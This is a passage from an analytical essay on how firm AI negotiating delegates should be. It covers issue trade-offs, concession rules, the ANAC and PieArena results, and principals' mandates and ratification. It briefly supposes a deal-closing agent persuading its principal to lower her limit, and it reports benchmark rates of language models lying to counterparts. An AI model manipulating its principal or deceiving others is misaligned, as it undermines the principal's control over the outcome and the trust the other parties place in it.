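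The usual reply is that the tester sets both walk-away points in a simulated negotiation, and so can score selling to Ben for 150 as a failure and walking away from him as a success.

During the talks, however, the delegate cannot easily tell an impossible deal from a slow one. The more its training favoured agreement, the longer it is likely to keep bargaining and the more it will concede before giving up.

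Ana's limit is also less fixed than the example suggests. It depends on how reliable the shop is and how long she can wait, and she may ask her agent about both. An agent trained to close deals could close more of them by persuading her that 200 is too much to insist on. Sometimes that would be good advice, but a test that takes the principal's limit as given could not be used to distinguish those cases from the others.

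## Holding to interests while varying the terms

When only the price is open, the question of firmness is just whether and how fast Ana's delegate should come down from 280 dollars. But Ana also cares about when Ben takes the bicycle and who pays for delivery. Suppose she wants 260 dollars including delivery, and Ben refuses to go above 240. If delivery would cost Ana 20 dollars, her delegate can accept 240 on condition that Ben picks the bicycle up himself. The delegate has given way on the price, but Ana is as well off as she would have been at 260 with delivery included.

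On this view, a delegate should be firm about how well its principal does but flexible about the terms. An evaluation based on this view would penalize a delegate for lowering its principal's return before trying other terms, and for losing a deal over a term the principal could have traded away.

### From a library window to *Getting to Yes*

The idea goes back at least to the 1920s and the American management thinker Mary Parker Follett. In a library, she wanted a window shut to keep the wind off her, while another reader wanted it open for fresh air. They opened a window in the next room, and neither gave up anything they cared about. Follett called this integration and distinguished it from compromise, where each side gives something up. Jones Patulli (2022) traces the idea through the human relations movement, which studied people's social needs at work, into theories of management,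 negotiation and cooperation.

The psychologist Dean Pruitt later named the approach "flexible rigidity", meaning rigid about goals and flexible about how to reach them. In experiments that he and S. A. Lewis published in 1975, pairs of people played a buyer and a seller negotiating prices for several goods at once. Pairs who treated the talks as a shared problem and exchanged more proposals were more likely to find deals that suited both. Pruitt thought high aspirations mattered as well, because two people who both give way quickly will settle on the first obvious compromise.

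Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized the approach in *Getting to Yes* (1981), where they advised negotiators to look behind positions (what people demand) to interests (why they demand it). Their best-known example is two children who quarrel over an orange and cut it in half. One eats the fruit and throws away the peel, and the other uses the peel in a cake and throws away the fruit.

### Trading one issue for another

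Few deals divide as neatly as the orange, but both sides can still gain from a trade when their priorities differ less. Suppose Ana and Ben have to settle both the price and the collection date. Ana values her best price at 60 points and her best date at 40. Ben values his best price at 40 and his best date at 60. If they don't reach a deal, each gets zero points.

If Ana and Ben meet halfway on both price and date, Ana gets 30 + 20 and Ben gets 20 + 30, so each has 50. If Ana gets her price and Ben gets his date, each has 60, and their combined total rises from 100 to 120.

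This kind of trade also makes it easier to be firm. Suppose Ana's delegate sets a target of 70 points. Many packages reach it, and Ben will like some more than others.

| What Ana gets | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Her best date and half the price range | 70 | 20 |
| 70% of the range on each issue | 70 | 30 |
| Her best price and a quarter of the date range | 70 | 45 |

All three packages are worth the same to Ana. If another seller offers Ben a bicycle that is worth 40 points to him, he will accept only the package that gives Ana her best price. A delegate that insists on 70% of everything loses the sale, although its demand is worth no more to Ana.

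Trading does not determine how the two sides share the gain. Once Ana has the price she wants and Ben has the date he wants, Ana can still push for concessions on the date, and Ben loses a point and a half for each point she gains. People who would reward firmness and people who would reward agreement can still disagree about whether her delegate should push past 60.

### Searching before conceding

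In 1972 the psychologists Kelley and Schenitzki described a bargainer who works through the packages at one level of profit before dropping to the next. Thirty years later Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, turned a similar idea into a program. After an opening exchange of offers, their agent works like this:

1. It scores its own last offer and takes that score as its target.
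2. It generates packages that are worth the same to it.
3. It sends the one that most resembles the counterpart's last offer.
4. It lowers the target, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, only when the two sides' offers stop getting closer.

The agent accepts as soon as the counterpart offers something worth more to the agent than the package it was about to send. It doesn't need to know the counterpart's preferences, because the counterpart would presumably be happy with its own offer, and a package close to that offer has a fair chance of being accepted too.

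In their worked example, a car dealer offers a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, and the customer asks for a yellow one at £21,000, immediately. The dealer values its own offer at a little over 0.55 and the customer's at 0.19. The program then generates three packages worth as much to the dealer as its first offer: yellow at £28,132 in five weeks, red at £26,568 in twelve, and violet at £28,506 in seven. It picks the yellow car as the closest to the customer's request, with a similarity score of 0.839 against 0.828 for the red. The margin is small, and similarity is only a guess at what the customer wants. A customer who cared only about money would have preferred the red car, which costs £1,564 less.

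Faratin and colleagues tested how much it matters to guess the counterpart's priorities accurately, using agents that negotiated over price, quality, time and a penalty for breaking the contract. When the agent knew the order of the counterpart's priorities, its offers were about as good for the counterpart as when it knew the exact weights. When it used random weights, its offers were clearly worse than when it assumed that all four issues mattered equally. So a delegate that knows nothing about Ben's priorities should treat them as equal until he gives it a reason not to.

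In full negotiations, two agents did best jointly when both searched for different terms at a fixed target and conceded only at a deadlock. Settling every issue at its midpoint would have given the pair a combined score of 1. A searching agent paired with one that alternated between searching and conceding reached 1.27, and paired with one that conceded throughout it reached 1.11. Two agents that chose between searching and conceding at random got 0.99. Faratin and colleagues call these results first approximations from single cases. Because the scores are combined, Ana cannot tell from them whether her own side would have gained by searching.

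Two searching agents took 19 of the 20 rounds allowed to reach agreement, while several other pairs finished in 12 to 14. The searching pair did best, but with a tighter deadline it might not have reached a deal.

A stubborn counterpart could also exploit the deadlock rule. If Ben keeps repeating the same offer, the talks stall, the delegate lowers its target a little, and Ben can then wait for the next stall. Searching for better packages delays this but doesn't prevent it.

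A fixed target can also make a delegate rigid. If the shop withdraws its offer of 200 for the bicycle, a deal with Ben matters more to Ana. A delegate that reviews its target only when offers stall would not account for this change.

### What language models did with business-school cases

Business schools use role-play to teach people to trade across issues. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models, all released in 2025, on cases of this kind. The benchmark measures joint welfare (the "total pie") separately from each side's share.

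In one case, a firm and a consultant it is hiring negotiate the start date, division, city, salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. The consultant values a signing bonus more than the same amount of salary, up to a limit set by a debt. A bonus costs the firm little more than salary does, so a larger bonus with a smaller salary can suit both sides. Twenty-three pairs of trained MBA students averaged 87.4% of the maximum joint welfare. Models that bargained with copies of themselves ranged from 75.4% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) to 96.0% (GPT-5). GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students, while several others, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0%, did significantly worse.

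The researchers then gave each model two extra modules, one to track what the counterpart seemed to want and one to plan each round. With these, no model did significantly worse than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3%, and the strongest models hardly changed. This suggests the weaker models could find good trades but often did not search for them without prompting.

Part of the improvement may come from the benchmark leaving runs without a verified agreement out of its averages. With the modules, Gemini-2.5-Flash's average rose from 75.4% to 86.0%, but its verified agreements fell from 20 in 20 runs to 12. Counting the other eight runs as zero would lower the 86.0% to about 52%. That is probably too harsh, because some of those runs may have failed only on the format of the final answer, but a principal would want to know which ones did.

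Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate against GPT-5. When they bargained only over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint welfare. In a job-offer case with seven issues, it took 46.2%, though its gap with the students was small enough to be chance. The students had just been coached in multi-issue bargaining, so it isn't clear that the extra issues were why GPT-5 lost its advantage.

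A smaller share can also be a better result. In Ana and Ben's two-issue example, 46% of 120 points is about 55, which is more than 50% of 100. The main PieArena ranking of models uses shares, so a model that finds the trade worth 60 to each side scores the same as one that splits everything evenly. In other 2026 tests, opening offers shaped multi-issue deals between models more than the parties' preferences did, which makes it harder to defend a ranking that cannot detect missed trades.

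One PieArena case involves a different sort of trade, in which an inventor licenses a compound to a firm and is more confident than the firm that regulators will approve it. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 60% and the firm puts it at 20%. A bonus of 10 million dollars, payable on approval, is then worth 6 million on average to the inventor and costs the firm 2 million by its own estimate. Both would gladly replace 4 million of the upfront payment with that bonus. But at least one of them has the odds wrong, so if a test scores each side by its own beliefs, some of the gain it records will not materialize.

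### When there is nothing to trade

If Ana and Ben have only a price to settle, they can't find a package that is better for both of them. As Faratin and colleagues point out, the same is true with several issues if the two sides' interests conflict to the same degree on each one. If Ana and Ben both valued the price at 60 and the date at 40, their scores for any deal would add up to 100. A delegate can try to add an issue, such as payment in instalments, but this helps only if the two sides value it differently.

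Sometimes the interests themselves conflict. In another PieArena case, a buyer wants a historic house for redevelopment, but the family will sell only if it stays residential permanently. No price can resolve this, so the right result is to walk away early. Weaker agents often kept haggling over money. Zhu and colleagues screened models for the benchmark using a case with no feasible deal, so the 13 models in the main results could all recognise such a case. A delegate trained always to look for another package may be slower to recognise when no deal is possible.

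### What trading gives away

To find a trade, the delegate needs some idea of Ben's priorities, but if each side simply states its own, one can gain by lying. Suppose Ana's delegate truthfully says that price matters more to her than the date, 60 to 40. Ben's real priorities are the reverse, but he claims they are the same as Ana's. The delegate now believes there is nothing to gain from trading and aims for an even split. Ben offers to let Ana have five sixths of the price range if he can choose the date. By the numbers he has given, each side gets 50, so the delegate accepts. Ben really gets about 67. Honest trading would have given them 60 each, so Ben gains about 7 points by lying and Ana loses 10.

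In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models that lied more than their counterparts took slightly larger shares, with a difference of about three percentage points between never lying and always lying. Several models lied less when there were more issues to negotiate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate fell from 50.4% in price-only cases to 23.3% in multi-issue cases. The researchers suggest that a negotiator discussing only price has few arguments except claims about costs, urgency and rival offers, which the other side cannot check.

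Ana's delegate could also keep quiet about her priorities and offer Ben a choice of packages, each worth 60 points to her. One gives her the whole price range and him the whole date range, which is worth 60 to him. Another gives her the whole date range and a third of the price range, which leaves him about 27. If Ben still claims that price matters more to him, 60 to 40, the two packages are worth the same by his own account, so he can take the first without exposing the lie. He then gets 60, the same as he would have by trading honestly. Ben can still work out Ana's priorities from the packages, but he does not learn her walk-away point, and revealing that would hurt her far more.

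The delegate has to be right about Ana's priorities as well as Ben's. If it has her weights backwards, and the date is really worth 60 points to her and the price 40, giving up the date to win the price leaves her with 40 points. Meeting Ben halfway on both issues would have given her 50 either way.

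## Adjusting firmness to the deadline and the counterpart

Suppose the shop's offer of 200 dollars for Ana's bicycle ends on Friday. On Monday her delegate has time to ask for 280 and wait, but by Friday morning it probably doesn't. It also has less reason to lower the price if three buyers are writing to it than if Ben is the only one. People who hold the fourth view think a delegate's firmness should depend on facts like these. They would test a delegate by changing the deadline or the counterpart and checking whether its concessions changed appropriately.

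Researchers have built negotiating programs this way since the 1990s. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) described software agents that bargained with each other to prepare quotes for British Telecom's customers. The customer-service agent's talks with the company's own design department were mostly cooperative, while its talks with the outside firms that checked customers' credit were purely competitive. So the agents needed several simple rules for making concessions and a way of combining them.

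### Conceding by the clock

The simplest rule looks only at the deadline:

share conceded by time *t* = *k* + (1 − *k*)(*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*)

Here *t* is the time since the talks began and *T* is the deadline. The share runs from 0, where the agent asks for its best price, to 1, where it asks for its walk-away point. The constant *k* is the share the agent gives up in its opening offer, and *β*, which can be any positive number, sets the shape of the curve. If Ana's delegate has a best price of 290 and a walk-away point of 200, it opens at 290 when *k* = 0 and at 281 when *k* = 0.1.

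When *β* is below 1, the agent holds its position until late and then concedes quickly, which Faratin and colleagues call a Boulware tactic. When *β* is above 1, it concedes most of its range early, and they call it a conceder. With *k* = 0, an agent with *β* = 0.2 has conceded 3% at half-time, one with *β* = 1 has conceded 50%, and one with *β* = 5 has conceded 87%. With a ten-day deadline, Ana's delegate would ask these prices:

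| Day | *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 290 | 272 | 225 |
| 5 | 287 | 245 | 212 |
| 8 | 261 | 218 | 204 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Every column ends at 200 because *β* changes when the delegate concedes but not how far. A buyer who knows the rule and can wait until day 10 therefore pays 200 in all three cases. Faratin and colleagues were aware of this, and noted that Boulware tactics assume a narrow range, in which the last offer is not very different from the first. Ana's range is 90 dollars wide, and her delegate would lose all of it to a patient buyer.

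Sierra, Faratin and Jennings proved in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* that two agents who both follow the rule always reach a deal if they have the same deadline and their ranges overlap. Under those conditions, firmness delays the deal but doesn't prevent it.

Suppose Ben's delegate follows the rule too, opening at 210 and rising to his limit of 300 by day 10. Suppose also that waiting is costly, so that a deal on day 10 is worth half as much to both sides as the same deal on day 0. Here is how the two delegates do with different values of *β*:

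| Ana's delegate | Ben's delegate | Price | Day | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 1 | *β* = 1 | 250 | 4.4 | 37 | 37 |
| *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 1 | 274 | 7.1 | 45 | 16 |
| *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.2 | 226 | 7.1 | 16 | 45 |
| *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 0.2 | 250 | 8.5 | 28 | 28 |

Ana's delegate gains more with 0.2 than with 1, whichever value Ben's uses, and the same is true for Ben's. But when both use 0.2, they settle at the same price as two milder delegates would, four days later, and each gains 28 instead of 37. In the earlier game of hidden commitments, a delegate facing a firm counterpart did better to give way, because otherwise it got nothing. Here the deadline eventually brings both sides to a deal, so neither delegate has that reason to give way.

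The side with less time gets worse terms. If both delegates use *β* = 1 but Ana's must finish by day 5, hers lowers its price twice as fast and they agree on about 237 instead of 250.

One of the rules in the 1998 paper treats counterparts, rather than time, as the resource that can run short. If *n* counterparts are still talking, the agent concedes the share *k* + (1 − *k*)e^(−*n*). With *k* = 0, it concedes 37% when one buyer is left, 5% when three are, and everything when none are. Ana's delegate would ask about 257 dollars if only Ben were interested and 286 if two others were too. This is close to what a sensible seller does, though the formula counts a casual enquiry the same as a serious buyer.

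### Conceding by imitation

Other rules are versions of tit-for-tat, in which the agent ignores the deadline and copies the counterpart's last move. Suppose Ben has offered 200, then 220, then 231, and Ana's delegate last asked 280.

- *Relative* tit-for-tat copies the percentage change. Ben's last step multiplied his offer by 1.05, so the delegate divides its price by 1.05 and asks 267.
- *Absolute* tit-for-tat copies the amount. Ben moved by 11 dollars, so the delegate asks 269. Sierra and colleagues add a small random change to this rule, to help the two sides out of a deadlock.
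- *Averaged* tit-for-tat copies the average percentage change over several recent offers. Ben's earlier step was larger, so the delegate concedes more and asks about 261.

If Ben went back from 231 to 220, the relative rule would raise the price again, though never above 290. If he repeated his offer, all three rules would eventually repeat the delegate's price (apart from any random change). Sierra and colleagues point out that two delegates who both wait to imitate each other can therefore bargain forever unless there is a time limit.

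Imitation protects a delegate from conceding without getting a concession in return, but not from a low opening offer. In the earlier example, where Ben opened at 120 against Ana's 290, copying amounts brought the price down to 205. Copying percentages is worse for Ana. This relative rule keeps the product of the two offers constant, so when her delegate has come down to 200, Ben has risen only to 174. Sellers nearly always quote the higher number, and the same percentage of a higher number is more dollars, so the relative rule tends to favour buyers.

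An agent can combine rules by giving each a weight. If the clock rule gives 280 and the imitation rule gives 268, and the delegate weights the clock rule three times as heavily, it asks for 277. The weights can also change during the talks. A delegate might mostly imitate Ben in the first week and mostly follow the clock in the last two days, which would end the stalemate between two imitators. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the 1998 paper did not claim to identify the best ones. In its experiments, programs bargained only over price and used one rule at a time.

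### A contest for negotiating programs

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010, lets research groups test their design choices against each other. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analyses the second contest, held in 2011. Eighteen teams from seven institutions entered programs, and each program bargained one to one with every other. Each pair took turns making offers that covered several issues at once and had three minutes to agree.

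Both programs knew all the possible deals. Each also knew its own score for every deal, between 0 and 1, but not its opponent's scores. In some scenarios a deal lost value as the clock ran. In one about buying a laptop, a deal at the deadline was worth only 42% of the same deal at the start. If the programs reached no deal, both scored zero. The organisers started a fresh copy of each program for every session, so it could learn about an opponent during the three minutes but could not remember it afterwards. (In 2021 and 2022 the organisers made learning about the other entrants the main challenge.)

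The teams designed the scenarios as well as the programs. The eight best programs went on to a final with new scenarios, where they were ranked by their average score over all sessions except those between two copies of the same program.

### How the programs treat soft and hard opponents

A tournament score does not show how a program got it, so Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker tested the entrants of the 2010 contest against two very simple opponents in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies* (2011). Hardliner always offers its own best deal. Conceder Linear follows the clock rule with *β* = 1.

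The researchers measured each program's *concession rate*, which is 0 if it only ever asks for its own favourite deal and 1 if it ends up offering its opponent's favourite. Suppose a program's favourite deal is worth 1 to it, its opponent's favourite is worth 0.16 to it, and the least it ever asks for is 0.3. It has given up 0.7 of a possible 0.84, so its concession rate is about 0.83.

Programs can be sorted into four types by whether they give ground to a soft opponent and to a hard one. A *conceder* gives ground to both, and a *competitor* gives ground to neither. A *matcher* gives ground only to the soft opponent, and an *inverter* only to the hard one.

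Agent K, the winner in 2010, was a competitor, conceding 12% to the soft opponent and 18% to the hard one. The runner-up, Yushu, was an inverter, conceding 11% to the soft opponent and 95% to the hard one. Agent Smith came last of the seven entrants and conceded the most to both, at 46% and 100%. But IAMcrazyHaggler came sixth after conceding only 5% to either opponent, so conceding little was not enough to do well.

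Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues repeated the test on the eight finalists of 2011:

| Program | Score in the final | Conceded to soft opponent | Conceded to hard opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 4% | 62% |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 22% | 91% |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 42% | 99% |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 23% | 44% |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 7% | 100% |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 14% | 64% |
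| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.678 | 17% | 88% |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 24% | 67% |

Against the soft opponent, programs that conceded less scored higher. Across the finalists and five simple programs added for comparison, the concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Against the hard opponent, Hardliner, programs that conceded more scored slightly higher, but the rate accounted for only 20% of the variation. A program gets nothing from Hardliner unless it accepts Hardliner's favourite deal, so conceding only part of the way is no better than not conceding.

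All eight finalists conceded more to the hard opponent, Hardliner, than to the soft one. *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* describes one of them, Nice Tit-for-Tat, which Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker designed to cooperate first and then respond in kind. It should have matched its opponents' behavior, but it also makes larger concessions when time is running out, so Hardliner only has to wait. An agent that imitates its counterpart but concedes more near the deadline can therefore reward the hard bargaining that imitation was meant to discourage.

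Adapting to the counterpart can therefore mean two opposite things. If Ben bargains generously, a matcher gives him a better price, while an inverter charges him more and saves its discounts for buyers who refuse to concede. In a single sale the inverter may well earn Ana more, because a small gain from a stubborn buyer is better than no sale. But if many delegates are inverters, stubborn buyers get better prices, and buyers who notice will become stubborn.

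### Why HardHeaded won, and where it would not have

HardHeaded profited from opponents like these. It lowers its demand on a schedule fixed before the talks begin, which its designers tuned on data from earlier scenarios. It has some flexibility, because it estimates from the opponent's offers which terms the opponent prefers. Among deals worth about the same to itself, it proposes the one the opponent seems to like best. This follows the previous section's advice to hold to interests while varying the terms, and it may explain part of the program's success. Baarslag and colleagues attribute the rest to cleverer opponents that eventually adapted to its demands.

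Gahboninho, the runner-up, uses its first offers to test whether the opponent is adapting to it. If the opponent is adapting, Gahboninho gives up almost nothing. If the opponent seems more stubborn than Gahboninho, it concedes to limit its losses. In the qualifying round, against all 18 entrants, Gahboninho scored 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708. HardHeaded finished ahead in the final, perhaps because the weaker programs had been eliminated, although the scenarios had also changed and the teams had been free to revise their programs.

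An agent's ranking can depend heavily on the contest. Agent K won in 2010, but the identical AgentK2 finished in the middle of the table in 2011, scoring about the same as three other programs. The rules had also changed, with the 2011 contest adding scenarios in which deals lose value over time.

IAMhaggler2011 conceded far more to the soft opponent than any other finalist did, yet it scored highest in the two scenarios where deals lost value fastest. In the laptop scenario it scored 0.750 against HardHeaded's 0.669. This is the clearest evidence from the final that how firm an agent should be depends on how much delay reduces a deal's value.

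HardHeaded did badly against copies of itself, averaging 0.576 in separate tests, compared with 0.913 against IAMhaggler2011. In the Energy scenario, which is about cutting electricity use at peak times, two copies never reached a deal. The contest did not count sessions between copies of the same agent. If we add them, using the averages that Baarslag and colleagues report for every pairing, HardHeaded falls to 0.727 and Gahboninho to 0.736, so Gahboninho wins. The organisers left these sessions out because they thought including them would bias the ranking. But they are some of the most important sessions for a company whose agent might serve both Ana and Ben.

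### What happens when entrants can switch

Baarslag and colleagues also asked which programs would still be used if teams could switch. Using the average score for every pairing, they checked whether any team in a given line-up could do better by switching to another finalist's program while the others kept theirs. A line-up is stable if no team would gain by switching.

For a single pair of negotiators, no combination of strategies was stable because the best responses formed a cycle. Nice Tit-for-Tat was the best choice against Gahboninho, scoring 0.716. Agent K was the best choice against Nice Tit-for-Tat, at 0.793, and Gahboninho was the best choice against Agent K, at 0.744. HardHeaded was not part of the cycle.

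They then looked at tournaments with eight places. When teams could choose only among the top three programs, two line-ups were stable. In one, all eight teams used Gahboninho, and 92% of starting line-ups led there through a series of profitable swaps. In the other, six used HardHeaded and two used IAMhaggler2011. When all eight programs were available, 37% of starting line-ups led to a stable group of seven Gahboninhos and one Nice Tit-for-Tat. The other 63% led to a repeating cycle of swaps in which HardHeaded always had the highest score.

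HardHeaded therefore does well as long as other programs adapt to it. This is clearest in the Energy scenario, because the two sides' interests conflicted strongly there. The only stable line-up had seven teams using Gahboninho and one using HardHeaded, and the HardHeaded team won. A second team that switched to HardHeaded would have lowered its own score, because the two hard programs would then have met each other. The game of hidden commitments works the same way.

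In a grocery-shopping scenario, most of the possible deals were poor for both sides, and programs had to search for the good ones. The only stable line-up was eight copies of IAMhaggler2011, and 54% of starting line-ups led to it. Programs that played tough rarely found the deals that were good for both sides. Being tough can apparently cost a delegate more when it has to search for a good deal with its counterpart than when it is only splitting a known amount. Ana's delegate would have to search in this way if it were settling price, delivery and repairs together.

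A stable line-up is not necessarily good for the people the programs represent. The test shows only whether one team could gain by changing its own program. It also covers only the eight finalists, and a new program could make any of the stable line-ups unstable.

The 2014 contest is another reason not to read too much into a high ranking. The program DoNA came second, but according to *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, every other program in the comparison outperformed it in a second experiment with fewer opponents and a greater variety of scenarios.

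### What a zero for no deal does to the ranking

ValueModelAgent came last in the 2011 final because of two of the eight scenarios. In the other six it averaged 0.793, second only to HardHeaded's 0.797, but it scored 0.037 in Energy and 0.137 in Nice or Die. The program never accepts a deal worth less than 0.7 to it, and in Energy a balanced compromise was worth about 0.69 to each side. Nice or Die has only three possible deals, which each side values at 1, 0.3 and 0.16, so the program could accept only the one that left its opponent with almost nothing.

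Failing to agree scored zero, so these two scenarios mattered far more than the others. Baarslag and colleagues note that in the other six, the worst program always got at least 80% of the best score. The final therefore largely measured how programs behaved when both sides wanted incompatible things. ValueModelAgent placed second across the other six scenarios but last overall, because it used a fixed limit that is reasonable in most talks but not in these two.

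The limit was a mistake under the contest's rules, since any deal was better than none. Ana's case is different because she can sell to the shop. In the scenario about buying a company, every possible deal was worth at least 0.5 to each side, before any reduction for time, so a program that walked away always lost at least that much compared with accepting the worst offer, less the same reduction. This scoring rewards programs for giving in at the last second and cannot show whether they walk away when they should. The organisers of a later contest gave each program a private walk-away value, so refusing some deals was correct.

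Changing the score for no deal can also reverse a ranking, even if the programs stay the same. In the game of hidden commitments, firmness scored higher than flexibility only while fewer than 40% of counterparts were firm. If an evaluation gives each side *n* points for no deal instead of zero, that threshold becomes 20/(50 − *n*). It rises to 67% with 20 points for no deal and falls to 25% with a penalty of 30 points. With 30 points for no deal, firmness scores higher against any mixture of counterparts. If half the counterparts are firm, the firm delegate therefore ranks below the flexible one when no deal scores zero and above it when no deal scores 20.

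The score for no deal should reflect what the principal would really have without one. If Ana's gain is measured from the shop's 200 dollars, no deal should score zero and a sale at 190 should score below zero. Zero is the wrong score for no deal when a test measures gains from some other point, as the 2011 contest did, or when failing to agree does more harm than losing a sale.

Average scores can also favour firmness because a large lead in one scenario can lift a program's average. HardHeaded had or shared the best score in only three of the eight scenarios. In Energy it came second to Gahboninho but far ahead of most other programs, and that counted heavily in its average. Counting wins instead of points would not solve this because, as Baarslag and colleagues warn, a program would then gain by hurting its opponent even when it also hurt itself, for example by delaying a deal that is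 losing value.

The programs could also exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes and learn from the pattern, which a delegate dealing with people cannot do. BRAMAgent repeats its favourite deal ten times while it works out what its opponent wants, but a buyer like Ben would probably have bought another bicycle before the tenth repeat.

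## Letting the principal set the limits

Ana may need the money for Thursday's rent, or she may be in no hurry and only curious what the bicycle would sell for. Her delegate can observe the deadline and Ben's concessions, but it can't tell from them which is true. People who hold the fifth view conclude that Ana should choose how firm to be, and that a delegate should be judged fully successful if it follows her instructions, whether they call for hard bargaining or a quick sale.

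Letting the principal set the limits is attractive to a developer whose agent serves both buyers and sellers, because the developer no longer has to decide how tough the agent should be for everyone. This approach assumes that principals can say what they want, and that saying it changes how the agent bargains.

### What a mandate contains

Ana's mandate might have four parts. The floor is 200 dollars, and the delegate may never sell for less. The target is 270, and the delegate should keep trying for it while time remains. The delegate may include the lock or deliver within the city, but it may not promise repairs. It may accept 240 or more without asking, but it must ask Ana about any offer between 200 and 240 and about any term the mandate doesn't cover.

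The floor is the easiest part to test, since a sale at 190 plainly breaks it. The target is harder to test because a delegate that sells at 245 has broken no rule, even though it may have given up 25 dollars without trying for them. Most of the bargaining happens between the floor and the target, where this mandate gives little guidance on how hard to push.

Ana could fill the gap by saying how much risk she will take. If she will accept at most a one-in-ten chance of losing Ben, the delegate should hold out for 260 only if it is at least 90% sure he won't walk away. Otherwise, it should take his offer of 240. A tester can check that instruction more easily than "be reasonable".

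Asking Ana can also lose the sale. Suppose Ben offers 230, and there is a one-in-ten chance that he buys another bicycle while the delegate waits for her reply. Her surplus at 230 is 30, so waiting costs her 3 dollars on average. At an offer of 205, it costs her 50 cents. It therefore makes sense to ask about offers close to the floor, where Ana is most likely to have doubts and loses the least by waiting.

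Ana could also require that no deal binds her until she approves it, a rule called *ratification*. This lets her catch her delegate's mistakes, and it can change the terms the other side offers.

### Approval as bargaining power

Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Diplomats bargain with each other, and each then needs approval at home from a legislature, a party or a set of interest groups. Putnam called all the agreements that would get one side's approval its *win-set*. Large win-sets make a deal more likely because they are more likely to overlap, but a small one can get a negotiator better terms because he can truthfully say his side would reject anything less. Schelling made the same point about delegates with strict instructions, though in Putnam's account the negotiator is limited by a vote at home.

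Putnam's examples include the Panama Canal treaties. American officials repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and President Carter wrote to Panama's leader that further concessions would endanger ratification. The Senate approved each treaty in 1978 with 68 votes.

The same requirement can block a deal that both negotiators wanted. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, where a government breaks its word because it would rather not comply, from involuntary defection, where it cannot get the agreement approved. A well-known example of involuntary defection is the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson had negotiated himself.

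Haller and Holden (1997) showed formally in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* that a group that must vote on its deals can gain by requiring more than a simple majority, because the deciding voter is then harder to satisfy.

A small example shows both the gain and the danger. Ana is selling a bicycle that her brother gave her. She has promised not to sell it without his approval, and he won't approve a price below 240 dollars. Buyers' limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 200 to 300 dollars. Once the talks begin, each side knows the other's limit, including the limit of anyone who must approve, and they split the difference. Ben, the buyer, may also have a partner who must approve, and who accepts only prices at least 40 dollars below Ben's limit.

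| Who else must approve | Chance of a deal | Ana's average gain | Ben's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| Ana's brother | 60% | 33 | 9 |
| Ben's partner | 60% | 9 | 33 |
| Both | 20% | 9 | 9 |

The brother's veto makes Ana lose two sales in five but still raises her average gain by 8 dollars. It helps her only because he is moderately strict. If he held out for 280, four sales in five would fail and her average gain would fall to 17. She breaks even when his minimum is about 267. When both sides need approval, each gets about a third of what they would have had if neither did.

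Ana's own approval would not give her this advantage, because her limit is the same as the one she gave her delegate. Ratification gives her bargaining power only if the person ratifying is harder to please than she is and Ben believes that person would use the veto. If he suspects that Ana would pay her brother to agree, he will treat the veto as a bluff.

Requiring approval can also make Ben more cautious. If he expects Ana to ask for another 10 dollars before approving the deal, he will hold 10 dollars back. Putnam noted that governments sometimes ask the other side's negotiator to obtain negotiating room at home before talks start. Similarly, Ben could ask whether the delegate has authority to sell, and deal only with one that does.

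### How lawyers divide the decision

Lawyers have long worked with limits like these. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most American states have adopted in some form, the client decides whether to settle a case. A lawyer who receives a settlement offer in a civil case must tell the client promptly, unless the client has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it. This exception lets the client give the lawyer a mandate in advance and specify which offers the lawyer must still bring back. The client can withdraw the authority at any time.

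The rules leave the lawyer more freedom over how to pursue the client's aims. Under their commentary, a lawyer need not press for every advantage a client might gain, but should defer to the client on questions such as expense and concern for third parties whom the case might harm. So the client decides the outcome, the lawyer mostly decides the method, and both have some say in how hard to push.

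Apart from the rules on lawyers' conduct, American states differ on whether the other side can rely on a lawyer's agreement to a settlement. Courts in Georgia will generally hold a client to a settlement that the client's lawyer agreed to without permission, if the other side did not know of any limit on the lawyer's authority. The client's complaint is then against the lawyer. In many other states, the settlement binds the client only if the lawyer actually had permission. If Ana's delegate sells for 190, Georgia's approach protects Ben, while requiring actual permission protects Ana.

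### Signed instructions

One way to avoid that dispute is to let the counterpart check the delegate's authority. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the user digitally signs documents called mandates. When she is present, she signs the exact basket of goods and the price. When she wants an agent to buy something later without her, she signs the conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a time window. The mandates give the shop and the bank evidence of what she authorised.

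A protocol of this kind is designed for payments, and haggling raises two further difficulties. First, if the seller's delegate can read "up to 300 dollars" in a signed mandate, the buyer has disclosed her walk-away point, although the seller needs to know only that the mandate covers the agreed price. Second, a signature proves that Ana gave an instruction, but not that she won't sign a different one tomorrow, so a signed floor is a weak commitment unless something prevents her from replacing it.

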